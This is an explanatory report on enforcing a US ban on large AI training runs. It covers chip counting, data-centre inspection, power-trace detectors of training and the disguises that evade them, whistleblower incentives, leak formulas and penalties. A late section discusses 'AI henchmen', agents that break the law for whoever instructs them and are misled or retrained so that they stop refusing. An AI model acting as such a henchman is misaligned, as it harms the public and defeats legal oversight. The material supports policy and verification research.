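| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hotels and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
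| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial electricity customers |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The figure depends heavily on one open analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose data-centre classifier recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. With concealment, they cannot rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They do not convert these findings into a probability,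 so the formulas cannot use them directly as p.

Some of the obstacles in the international analysis apply mainly between countries. A foreign government might refuse access to its airspace or its utilities' records. The US government, enforcing its own law against a US company, could fly over any suspect building, obtain the electricity bills and then ask a judge for a search warrant. A national ban should be easier to enforce against domestic companies than that analysis suggests.

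People outside government can also follow the construction of the largest data centres through commercial satellite images and announcements of chip purchases, according to a specialist in satellite imagery interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of open-source intelligence about AI. The research group Epoch AI has done this with permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites in Epoch's catalogue house 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though Epoch looked only for large sites.

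The authorities also have more time to detect the building than the training run itself, because the cooling plant must be in place before training starts and will usually still be there afterwards. The time before training matters most with executives who think a finished model would protect them from punishment.

### Counting the chips

An authority could look for missing chips instead of hidden buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest. They estimate this would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

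If the million chips were all H100s in one place, they could reach a low threshold, such as 10^25 operations, in about seven hours. Nobody suggests that they are in one place, but 1% of them would be enough for a month-long run of that size. To rule out such a run by counting chips alone, an authority would have to account for all but 0.05% of the world's stock. For a month-long run of 5 × 10^26 operations, it would have to account for all but about 2.4%.

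Counting chips works better against a single large company. Its suppliers know how many chips they delivered, and auditors could compare the invoices with what inspectors find in its declared data centres. A company that had bought 500,000 chips would have to explain why inspectors found only 490,000. Baker and colleagues regard financial audits and suppliers' records as supplementary evidence, partly because companies can forge documents, but a company's forged records would still have to match its suppliers' records.

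In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over hunting for secret data centres. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to detect and that better methods for training across several locations will make individual buildings less important. Chips also come from very few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies produce the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An authority with access to these firms could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Existing chips are harder to track because their owners would have to declare them when the ban began, and smuggled ones may never be registered.

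The law must also say how many chips count as a site. The treaty draft limited unregistered clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. It also prohibited training one model across many small clusters, but inspectors who found one of those clusters would have had trouble proving that it belonged to a larger project.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft, has since tightened the definition. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners would now also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters, which reduces the gain from cheating. It also means using five times as many clusters, because each can contain fewer chips, and the extra locations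 raise the chance of detection.

MIRI thinks such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of places. The cost figures are less certain, because they extrapolate from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, and as of April 2026 MIRI had released only a summary of the work. Still, an authority can easily change a definition, so the change would be worthwhile even if its effect were much smaller.

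### Inspecting a declared data centre

A large AI company may not need a hidden site, because it already has hundreds of thousands of chips in known data centres. Under the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, the company could keep using those chips to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would then have to show that it was using none of them to train a forbidden model, or at least too few to finish one.

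They could start by inspecting data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave, which requires permission to enter but no new technology. Other industries already work under closer supervision than this. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by allowing short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, with no right to refuse, although no member has ever used this power.

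Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips and check whether any have been moved. They learn little from a visit about what the chips are computing, because a rack of servers looks much the same during training as during inference.

Computing records can help reveal a secret training run. A cloud company knows who rented its chips, how many and for how long, so a customer who took 10,000 H100s for a month would be easy to notice. Cloud providers already sell tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, which is a similar problem. The records are much weaker evidence when a developer owns its data centres, because the developer then keeps its own records. Measurements from the chips do not fully solve this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current AI chips provide few readings an outsider can trust and that a resourceful owner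 can modify them.

Scher and Thiergart therefore propose "compute accounting". The operator lists every job its chips have done, and inspectors rerun some of those jobs on computers that both sides trust. Once the inspectors have confirmed enough of the list, they check whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden run.

How accurate the accounts of computing use must be depends on the threshold. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 3 million chip-days available each month. A training run of 10^25 operations would use just under 10% of one month's capacity, or less than 1% of a year's capacity if the operator spread it over the year. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would use about 40% of a year's capacity. Accounts accurate to within 5% would easily expose the larger run but could miss the smaller one if it were spread over a year.

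Electricity meters alone cannot provide that accuracy, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the type of calculation and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that power readings alone set only a loose limit on how much undeclared computation could have taken place, though re-running the declared work tightens that limit considerably.

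### Recognising training from its power use

Power readings are more useful for telling what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results before starting the next step. Their power use rises and falls together, roughly once a second. Inference has no such regular rhythm, because customers' requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

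Researchers can detect this difference on a single chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports an experiment that used a sensor on the power supply of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, the researchers' software distinguished training from inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. The researchers then disguised the training in four ways. A version of the software built to resist disguises, but given no examples of the one being tested, still detected at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases.

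The fourth case suggests that software that learns from examples of forbidden work has a general weakness, since it may miss work unlike those examples. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tried a similar approach using more than 1,400 recordings of the chips' own readings. That approach was 98% accurate overall, but detection fell to 43% against one disguise it had not learned, according to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026).

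Kimpson's own monitor is trained only on permitted work and flags anything else. In tests on one H200 GPU, it flagged at least 99.9% of training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are very good, but the monitor depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out one permitted activity, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, so whoever was running it would at least know something was wrong. Contaminated recordings were worse, because the monitor could then miss training with no sign of a fault. Inspectors can check for this by running known training to see whether the alarm goes off, but this does not expose every kind of contamination. Kimpson also used a very small model and did not test the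 monitor against someone who kept adjusting their behaviour to evade it.

Inspectors would also face about 270,000 false alarms a day if every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre produced one every 8.8 hours. That is a crude extrapolation from a single false alarm. A real system would probably look for thousands of chips raising alarms at once, which is what a large training run should cause. Nobody has yet shown how well this works at full scale.

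A cheaper option is one meter for the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks the rhythm of training in the building's power use, even as that rhythm speeds up and slows down. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings from data centres doing inference. The software needs only two meter readings a second.

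The most effective disguise tested hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute readings. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an authority watching a thousand data centres would get about one false alarm a day, few enough for inspectors to investigate each one.

The disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result in small training experiments. If the same held for a large run, a month's work for 10,000 chips would take about 1.9 to 3.7 months. The company would have to pay for the extra chip time, and inspectors would have longer to find the run. The one-day figure does not mean that detection would become certain over those months, because a disguise that works one day may well work the next.

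Kimpson and colleagues stress that their evidence comes from a mathematical model of a data centre, with no measurements from a real one. The meter detects a rhythm that other machinery can also produce, so an alarm would justify an investigation but could not prove an offence by itself.

Even a perfect training detector could not prove a violation by itself, because a ban on runs above 10^25 operations allows smaller ones, and a data centre may lawfully be doing several. Inspectors would have to show that the training was for one model and add up the operations it used. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model spends much of the process generating answers, which closely resembles serving customers.

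### Checks that are ready and checks that are not

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in theory verify compliance with an agreement on its own. Three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence agencies. The other three are technical, and none can yet be relied on against a determined violator.

One technical layer uses security features inside the chips. A chip could sign a tamper-resistant record of the jobs it had run, and could even block forbidden ones. Nvidia and others already sell chips with some of the necessary features, but Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to defeat them, as they have many earlier security chips. Fixing hardware flaws might mean replacing the chips, and the researchers calculate that 4 million new H100s would cost $120 billion.

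A second layer would use separate devices to record the data passing between chips and compare it with the operator's account. Authorities could add some of these devices to existing data centres, but capturing all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips. The third layer would combine power meters and other sensors with re-running declared jobs. The experiments on power use are early steps towards it. It would also need small computing centres that both the company and the inspectors trust, which do not yet exist.

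Scher's 2026 paper gives a wider list of 28 mechanisms, compiled for a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Such a ban would be harder to enforce than one on large training runs. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to produce about half of the algorithmic advances in two well-known models, and he knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Eight of the mechanisms are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring organisations known to do risky work, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

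Several of these methods would also help enforce a training ban. Inspectors could use software to review the code for every large job in a declared data centre, or station auditors inside the company. They could also test the company's products for improvements that its declared training cannot explain. Such a test might reveal that a company is using a secret model to improve its legal ones, though Scher warns that scientists cannot yet predict a model's abilities well enough for the result to be conclusive. He rates whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work as the easiest methods to introduce. Checks on how chips are used still need substantial research, and he considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

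If the Sanders-Casar pause began tomorrow, the government could send inspectors, count chips and demand invoices, electricity bills and cloud records. But it would have no proven way to show that a working data centre was doing only inference.

### The weakest part of the system

A company planning a violation would choose the place where it was least likely to be caught, so Baker and colleagues conclude that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. If p₁ is the chance of catching a forbidden run in a declared data centre and p₂ is the chance of catching one at a hidden site, the p that matters for deterrence is approximately the smaller of the two.

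Suppose p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 30%. The company would use a hidden site, so p would be 30%, just short of the 33% needed in the earlier example of a company that doubted the government would dissolve it. Raising p₁ to 99% would add no deterrence, because the company would still use the hidden site.

Several checks on the same place reinforce each other. If two independent checks each have a 50% chance of finding a violation, there is a 75% chance that at least one will find it. This is why Baker and colleagues want every layer to cover both declared and hidden computing. They acknowledge that the weakest-part rule is approximate, since the least-watched option might cost a company too much to use. A company could also combine small violations in several places, so they suggest setting the limit for each place below the overall limit.

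For a large company in the first year or two of a ban, declared data centres are probably the weakest part of enforcement, because the chips are already there and the tools for checking what they are used for are still experimental. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites will become the weakest part as dangerous models require fewer chips. They worry less about declared data centres because the authorities could always cut the power. The authorities could do so, but it would be a drastic step against a company whose customers include hospitals, banks and government departments, and officials would hesitate to take it because of an ambiguous meter reading.

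Until those tools are ready, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and only slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers efficiently, because sending text answers requires them to exchange very little data, but they would be poor at training a frontier model together, which requires them to exchange enormous amounts. Scher and Thiergart believe this would take only minor changes to existing technology and would not require the company to reveal its code. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody restored the fast connections between groups, but checking cables and switches is much easier than working out what 100,000 chips are computing.

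## Who would have to know: employees, suppliers and AI systems

Even a company that could evade the meters and inspectors would need people to carry out a secret run, and any of them could report it. The chance that someone would depends on how many people know about the run and what might persuade one of them to speak.

### How many people a secret run would involve

Companies don't publish the size of their training teams, but the credits in their technical reports give a rough idea. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists about 200 people, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 about 280, and Meta's report on Llama 3 more than 500. A secret project could do without some of these people, such as those who prepared the model for release, but it would also need accountants, technicians and others whom the credits mostly leave out.

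The table gives a rough guess for a run of 10^25 operations or somewhat more, in a data centre the company already owns. The first row draws on the credits, and the other rows are assumptions.

| Group | What they would notice | Rough number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | The model itself, the number of chips and the length of the run | 50 to 300 |
| Data-centre and network staff | Thousands of chips working on one job for weeks | 20 to 100 |
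| Finance and purchasing | Chip time and electricity that no legal product explains | 5 to 20 |
| Lawyers and compliance staff | Questions about the ban, and the records prepared for inspectors | 5 to 20 |
| Executives and directors | The decision and its budget | 5 to 20 |
| Cloud, chip and power suppliers | Unusual orders or loads | 0 to 50 |

That makes between 85 and 510 people. The table leaves out external auditors because the company would have to deceive them, not recruit them.

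Some of these people would not need to know that the run was illegal. A technician replacing failed chips might believe the chips were serving customers. Engineers would be harder to fool, because anyone who knows how many chips a job used, and for how long, can work out whether it broke the limit. The company could limit what each team knew, but that would slow the work, and every cover story would have to match the records shown to inspectors.

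Builders, electricians and probably local officials would also have to know about a hidden site. Spreading the training run across many small clusters would be harder to keep secret, because it would take far more technicians.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The closest evidence on who exposes a company's wrongdoing comes from financial scandals. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Dyck, Morse and Zingales read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. In 64 cases the company itself did, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis.

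Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152 cases. Employees were the largest group, but they exposed only 17% of these cases. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, while journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, exposed 7%.

These are shares of the frauds that somebody discovered, and many frauds may never come to light, so the 17% is not the chance that an employee will expose a given fraud. The comparison with a training ban is also imperfect, because short sellers and analysts find fraud by studying company accounts. A secret run costing a few hundred million dollars might not stand out in the accounts of a company that spends tens of billions. Detection would then depend more on employees.

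More than a third of the employee whistleblowers concealed their identity. Among those who gave their names, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Staff at an AI company might also own shares that would lose much of their value if the authorities found the banned run. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around each revelation.

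Financial rewards seem to make employees more willing to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study, compared with 14% of those in other industries. The three rewards already settled when the study appeared were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

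Dyck and colleagues checked whether something else about healthcare could explain the gap. Employees in other regulated industries were no more likely to speak up, and accounting for flatter management structures made little difference. The rewards also didn't seem to attract baseless claims, since a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries. But the percentages imply that employees exposed only about nine healthcare cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

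Legal protection without a reward looked less effective. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave corporate whistleblowers new protection, but the researchers found no evidence that it made employees more likely to expose fraud. Their data ended two years later, which left little time for an effect to appear.

### What a reward would have to look like

In 2010, Congress extended rewards to securities violations in general. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) states that an informant whose tip leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions receives 10% to 30% of the money. In the year to September 2026, the agency received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

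SEC whistleblower awards vary widely from year to year. They totaled $600 million in 2023, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. The SEC also turned down 275 claimants in 2025, as Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) reports, though a single award in April 2026 exceeded $50 million.

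The figures show that many people will send tips to a government that offers money, but not how many would have done so without the offer or how many violations would otherwise have stayed hidden. One weakness of rewards is that an informant gets paid only if the agency brings a case and wins. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 784 three years earlier. An AI engineer deciding whether to risk a career would have to consider whether the government still wanted to enforce the ban.

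The SEC's percentages would give an informant between $210 million and $630 million of the $2.1 billion fine in the earlier worked example. That is probably more than almost any engineer would lose by reporting. But if a court dissolved the company or ordered the model deleted without imposing a fine, an informant paid by percentage would get nothing. A ban that relied on such penalties would need a fixed reward, perhaps $50 million, written into the law.

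### How long a group can keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how quickly secrets come out. He wanted to show that supposed conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have collapsed long ago. Let N be the number of people who know, and s the chance that any one of them exposes the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance of exposure within t years is then

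1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − s)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − s)^N, is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a year. The rest of the formula accumulates that risk over time. Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) amended the general version for groups whose size changes, but the version for a constant group stands.

Grimes estimated the leak rate, s, from three scandals that insiders had exposed. He counted 30,000 people over six years for PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme; 6,700 people over 25 years for the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and 500 people over six years for the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gave the lowest rate, about 4 leaks per million people per year, and the FBI case gave the highest,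 about 245.

The table applies both rates to groups of different sizes.

| People who know | Within 1 year, lowest rate | Within 1 year, highest rate | Within 5 years, lowest rate | Within 5 years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 2% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 7% | 0.6% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 20% | 2% | 66% |

For a group of 1,000, the chance of a leak within five years could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 66%, too wide a range to predict much. But leaks alone would rarely stop a run in progress, because even at the highest rate, 1,000 people would have only about a 5% chance of exposing a three-month run before it finished.

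Leaks could still deter a company that worries about the years afterwards. With 300 people and the highest leak rate, the risk of a leak passes 5% after about nine months. In the worked example, a 5% risk was enough to deter when the whole company was at stake. When directors doubted that threat, the risk had to be 33%, which would take more than five and a half years to pass. At the lowest leak rate, even 5% would take over 40 years to reach.

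Grimes's rates are probably too low for a company. He deliberately chose numbers that favoured the conspirators, and for PRISM he counted every NSA employee, although most probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 knew, the same calculation gives a rate 30 times higher. Intelligence staff can also go to prison for revealing secrets, whereas an engineer who reported an illegal training run to the authorities would be helping to enforce the law. Researchers often move between AI companies, and those who leave still know what they worked on, so the number of people who could talk would grow over time.

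But the rates could also be too high. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which he acknowledges may bias the estimate upwards. A company can keep a secret for years, as Volkswagen did with its emissions cheating. Grimes also assumed that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, which his own cases cast doubt on. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic failures, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years before the scandal became public. A regulator that received thousands of tips might overlook the one that mattered.

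The formula also assumes that people act independently and that the risk of a leak stays constant. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls the process memoryless, meaning that a secret is as likely to come out in its fifth year as in its first. In a real company, the risk might jump after layoffs or a quarrel among executives. It might stay low for years if everyone on the project held valuable shares and had helped to break the law.

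The highest rate seems a better guide than the lowest for a company whose staff can lawfully report a crime, and a large reward could push the true rate even higher. The company's best defence would be to tell fewer people. At the highest rate, cutting the number of people who know from 1,000 to 100 reduces the five-year risk from 66% to 11%.

### What the law offers a whistleblower

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself, to the state attorney general or federal authorities. The law might protect a safety researcher who learned of a secret training run and reported it, but it would not protect an accountant who reported a strange electricity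 bill.

California's general whistleblower law would help the accountant more, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to the government. That would include a breach of a federal training ban. Neither law provides payment for information.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect people nationwide who report AI-related violations of federal law or serious security weaknesses, but it too would offer no reward. As far as the public record shows, Congress has not passed it.

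The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would similarly protect current and former employees and contractors who report any breach of federal law on the development, deployment or operation of AI. This is broad enough to include a training ban passed later. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights. The draft offers no payment for the information itself.

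It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or someone inside the company with authority to act. It does not cover reports to journalists, even though journalists exposed 13% of the cases in the fraud study, and nearly a quarter when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to bigger frauds.

The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, while leaving general state laws in place. California's general whistleblower law should therefore remain in force, but courts might have to decide whether SB 53's whistleblower protections would too.

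An insider might still qualify for a reward under existing law. A company that hid an illegal run from its investors could be committing securities fraud, in which case the SEC's whistleblower rewards would apply. If the company also sold AI services to the government and falsely certified that it was obeying the law, the insider might be able to claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Both routes are speculative, and an engineer would probably need a lawyer to find them. A ban that promised a reward in plain terms would reach more potential whistleblowers.

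The House draft would also require large developers to hire a licensed verification organisation to audit them every six months, and to give it access to records, staff and systems. These outside auditors would review safety practices, but with that access they might also notice a large computing job that wasn't in any official plan.

In the study by Dyck and colleagues, half of the financial auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way. An AI auditor whom the developer chooses and pays would have a similar reason to stay quiet. A clear legal duty may partly overcome this, since auditors' share of fraud exposures rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron scandal and a new standard that gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The House draft would let the government revoke an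 auditor's licence, and would require auditors to report a violation to the Attorney General within seven days if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### When AI does more of the research

All these estimates assume that people do most of the work, which is becoming less true. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models to rate who led the work. People still supervised that work, so the figures don't mean that the company could have hidden it from a quarter of its staff.

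If the trend continues, however, a company could run a secret project with far fewer people. If AI systems reduced the number who had to know from 300 to 50, the chance of a leak within five years would fall from 30% to about 6% at Grimes's highest rate. The remaining 50 would probably be senior people with large shareholdings, who would have the most to lose by talking. Automation would do less to reduce the number of technicians and suppliers. The AI systems' activity logs could also become evidence if the company kept them.

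An AI system might also refuse to help. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever instructs them. A henchman may behave well most of the time, but it breaks the law whenever doing so would benefit that person and is unlikely to be caught.

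O'Keefe and colleagues start from how the law treats human agents. People who act for someone else still have their own duty to obey the law, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains in its analysis of the proposal. An engineer who receives an illegal order can therefore refuse it and has a personal reason to do so. An AI system that replaced the engineer would have no such duty today. The proposal would impose one directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that comply. O'Keefe and colleagues think current models can already read and reason about laws well enough to make this practical, and they note that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law.

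If the AI systems that write a company's training code refused to work on an illegal run, the company could lose the secrecy it gained from automation. It would have to bring people back into the project or use older or weaker systems that did not refuse, and those systems would slow it down.

The proposal has serious difficulties here because the company that wants to break the law also trains the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that there may be a market for AI henchmen, but a developer could build its own. They make their strongest case for AI agents that exercise government power, and they are unsure how far the requirement should extend beyond those agents. They are also unsure which laws an agent should follow, though they consider core criminal law more important than specialised rules. A ban on training above 10^25 operations could be either, depending on how Congress wrote it.

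An agent would also need to know that the run was illegal. The company could tell it that regulators had approved the work, or divide the project among thousands of agents so that none of them saw the total computation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues more broadly that existing laws were not designed for huge numbers of small decisions by AI agents, and that many of them depend on concepts such as intent that don't apply easily to machines. If each agent's part of an illegal run looks legal on its own, it is hard to say which agent should have refused.

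Even a refusal would not alert anyone outside the company, because the proposal asks agents to decline illegal work, not to report it. An agent that contacted regulators on its own initiative would be a stronger safeguard, but it might mistakenly accuse innocent companies or reveal trade secrets.

The company could instead try to remove the refusal by retraining the agent. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would also forbid this if the agent was above the threshold. The retraining might use too little computing power for any meter to detect, but the engineers who did it would know why the company had asked them to.

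## What penalties can and cannot do

Once an insider or inspector exposes a secret training run, the government could fine or dissolve the company, revoke its licence, imprison its executives or confiscate the model. If the run is still going, officials could also switch off the chips. Whether a company defies the ban depends on which of these it expects, because a fine may cost less than the model is worth, while switching off the chips could leave the company without a finished model.

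### What current laws punish

No law in force in early December 2026 punishes frontier training itself. Existing laws punish companies that fail to publish safety plans, report incidents or cooperate with regulators, and most of the fines are tiny for a frontier developer.

The European Union's AI Act has the largest penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The $2.1 billion fine in the earlier worked example used the same percentage. A provider risks such a fine if it neglects its duties on documentation, copyright or safety, withholds information, or refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of training a model with more than 10^25 operations, or of learning that they will.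 A company that hid such a run might therefore break the Act, but only by failing to notify the Commission. If the company never offered the model in Europe, it could argue that the Act did not apply.

Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish required safety documents or report serious incidents, makes false statements about catastrophic risk, or ignores its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A hundred penalties of $3 million would total less than half a percent of the $70 billion gain in the worked example.

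The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by the Republican Josh Hawley, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that refused, and anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access, so a company could use a secret model internally without deploying it. The company would still face the daily fine if it withheld information about the model that the department had requested.

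At the minimum rate, the fines would take about 190 years to reach $70 billion. The programme would expire after seven years, and a company that refused to take part from the first day would by then owe about $2.5 billion. A court could set a higher rate, because the bill has no maximum. In June 2026, LegisLetter's legislation-tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to committee in September 2025.

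### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would add

The Sanders-Casar bill would punish illegal training with up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms would apply to "certain company decisionmakers" and to individuals unaffiliated with a company, if they broke the law recklessly. That probably means senior executives and anyone who independently trained a forbidden model on rented chips. The Standard reports that other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

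In American criminal law, recklessness usually means that someone knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. Prosecutors would have to prove more than carelessness, unless the final text defined recklessness differently, but they would not have to prove that an executive wanted to break the ban or was certain of doing so. Suppose an engineer warns the chief executive that a training job will probably pass 10^25 operations within a week, and the chief executive lets it continue without asking for the figures. A jury could well call that reckless. It would be less likely to convict a chief executive who never received the warning, even if the company's controls were poor.

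Recklessness would also be easier to prove than knowledge under a ban based on capabilities. If a developer's own forecasts had shown a serious chance that the model would have forbidden abilities, prosecutors could argue that starting the training run was reckless.

Junior engineers seem unlikely to face prison under this wording, and that could help enforcement. Engineers can more safely testify against whoever ordered a secret run if they don't risk 20 years in prison for working on it. Some AI company employees already support the bill publicly. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But a ten-year industry ban could discourage engineers who had worked on a secret run from reporting it, so the law would need to exempt people who come forward.

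Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and could forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes the corporate death penalty as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter (the document that creates a corporation) and permanently ending its business. Losing an authorisation could be much milder. Google could still run its search engine if it lost permission to develop advanced AI, but not if a court dissolved it.

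During the initial pause, no company would hold an AI licence yet, so the government would have none to revoke. Officials could threaten to refuse licences later, which would matter most to companies that sell little except AI.

The table compares what each penalty would do to the decision to train in secret.

| Penalty | Effect on the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Lowers the profit if the company gets caught | Current maximums are far below the possible gain |
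| Forfeiture of the model and profits | Removes the gain if the company gets caught | Copies and knowledge may survive |
| Loss of licence | Ends future income from advanced AI | Costs a company with other businesses much less |
| Seizure or shutdown of chips | Prevents the company from finishing the run or starting another | Officials must act in time and may disrupt customers |
| Prison | Gives decision-makers a personal loss | Prosecutors must prove what each person knew |
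| Industry ban | Interrupts a specialist's career | Matters little to someone rich enough to retire |
| Dissolution | Puts the whole company at risk | The government may be unwilling to do it |

### Why prison might deter executives

An executive's share of a company fine is small. If a secret run added $70 billion to the value of the $1.4 trillion company, a hired executive who owned 0.1% of it would gain $70 million, while their share of a $2.1 billion fine would be $2.1 million. If the company kept the model, the executive would still gain about $68 million even if detection were certain.

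Prison changes this calculation much more. A 5% chance of serving 20 years is an expected sentence of one year. This executive already owns shares worth $1.4 billion, so another $70 million would make little difference to their life, while a long sentence would ruin it. The threat may work less well on a founder who owns a fifth of the company and would gain $14 billion, particularly one who also hopes the model will bring them power or a place in history.

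Companies can often pay their executives' legal costs and sometimes their fines, but they can't serve a prison sentence for them. A company could offer higher pay in advance to compensate for that risk, but a bonus that only made sense as payment for breaking the law would be useful evidence for prosecutors.

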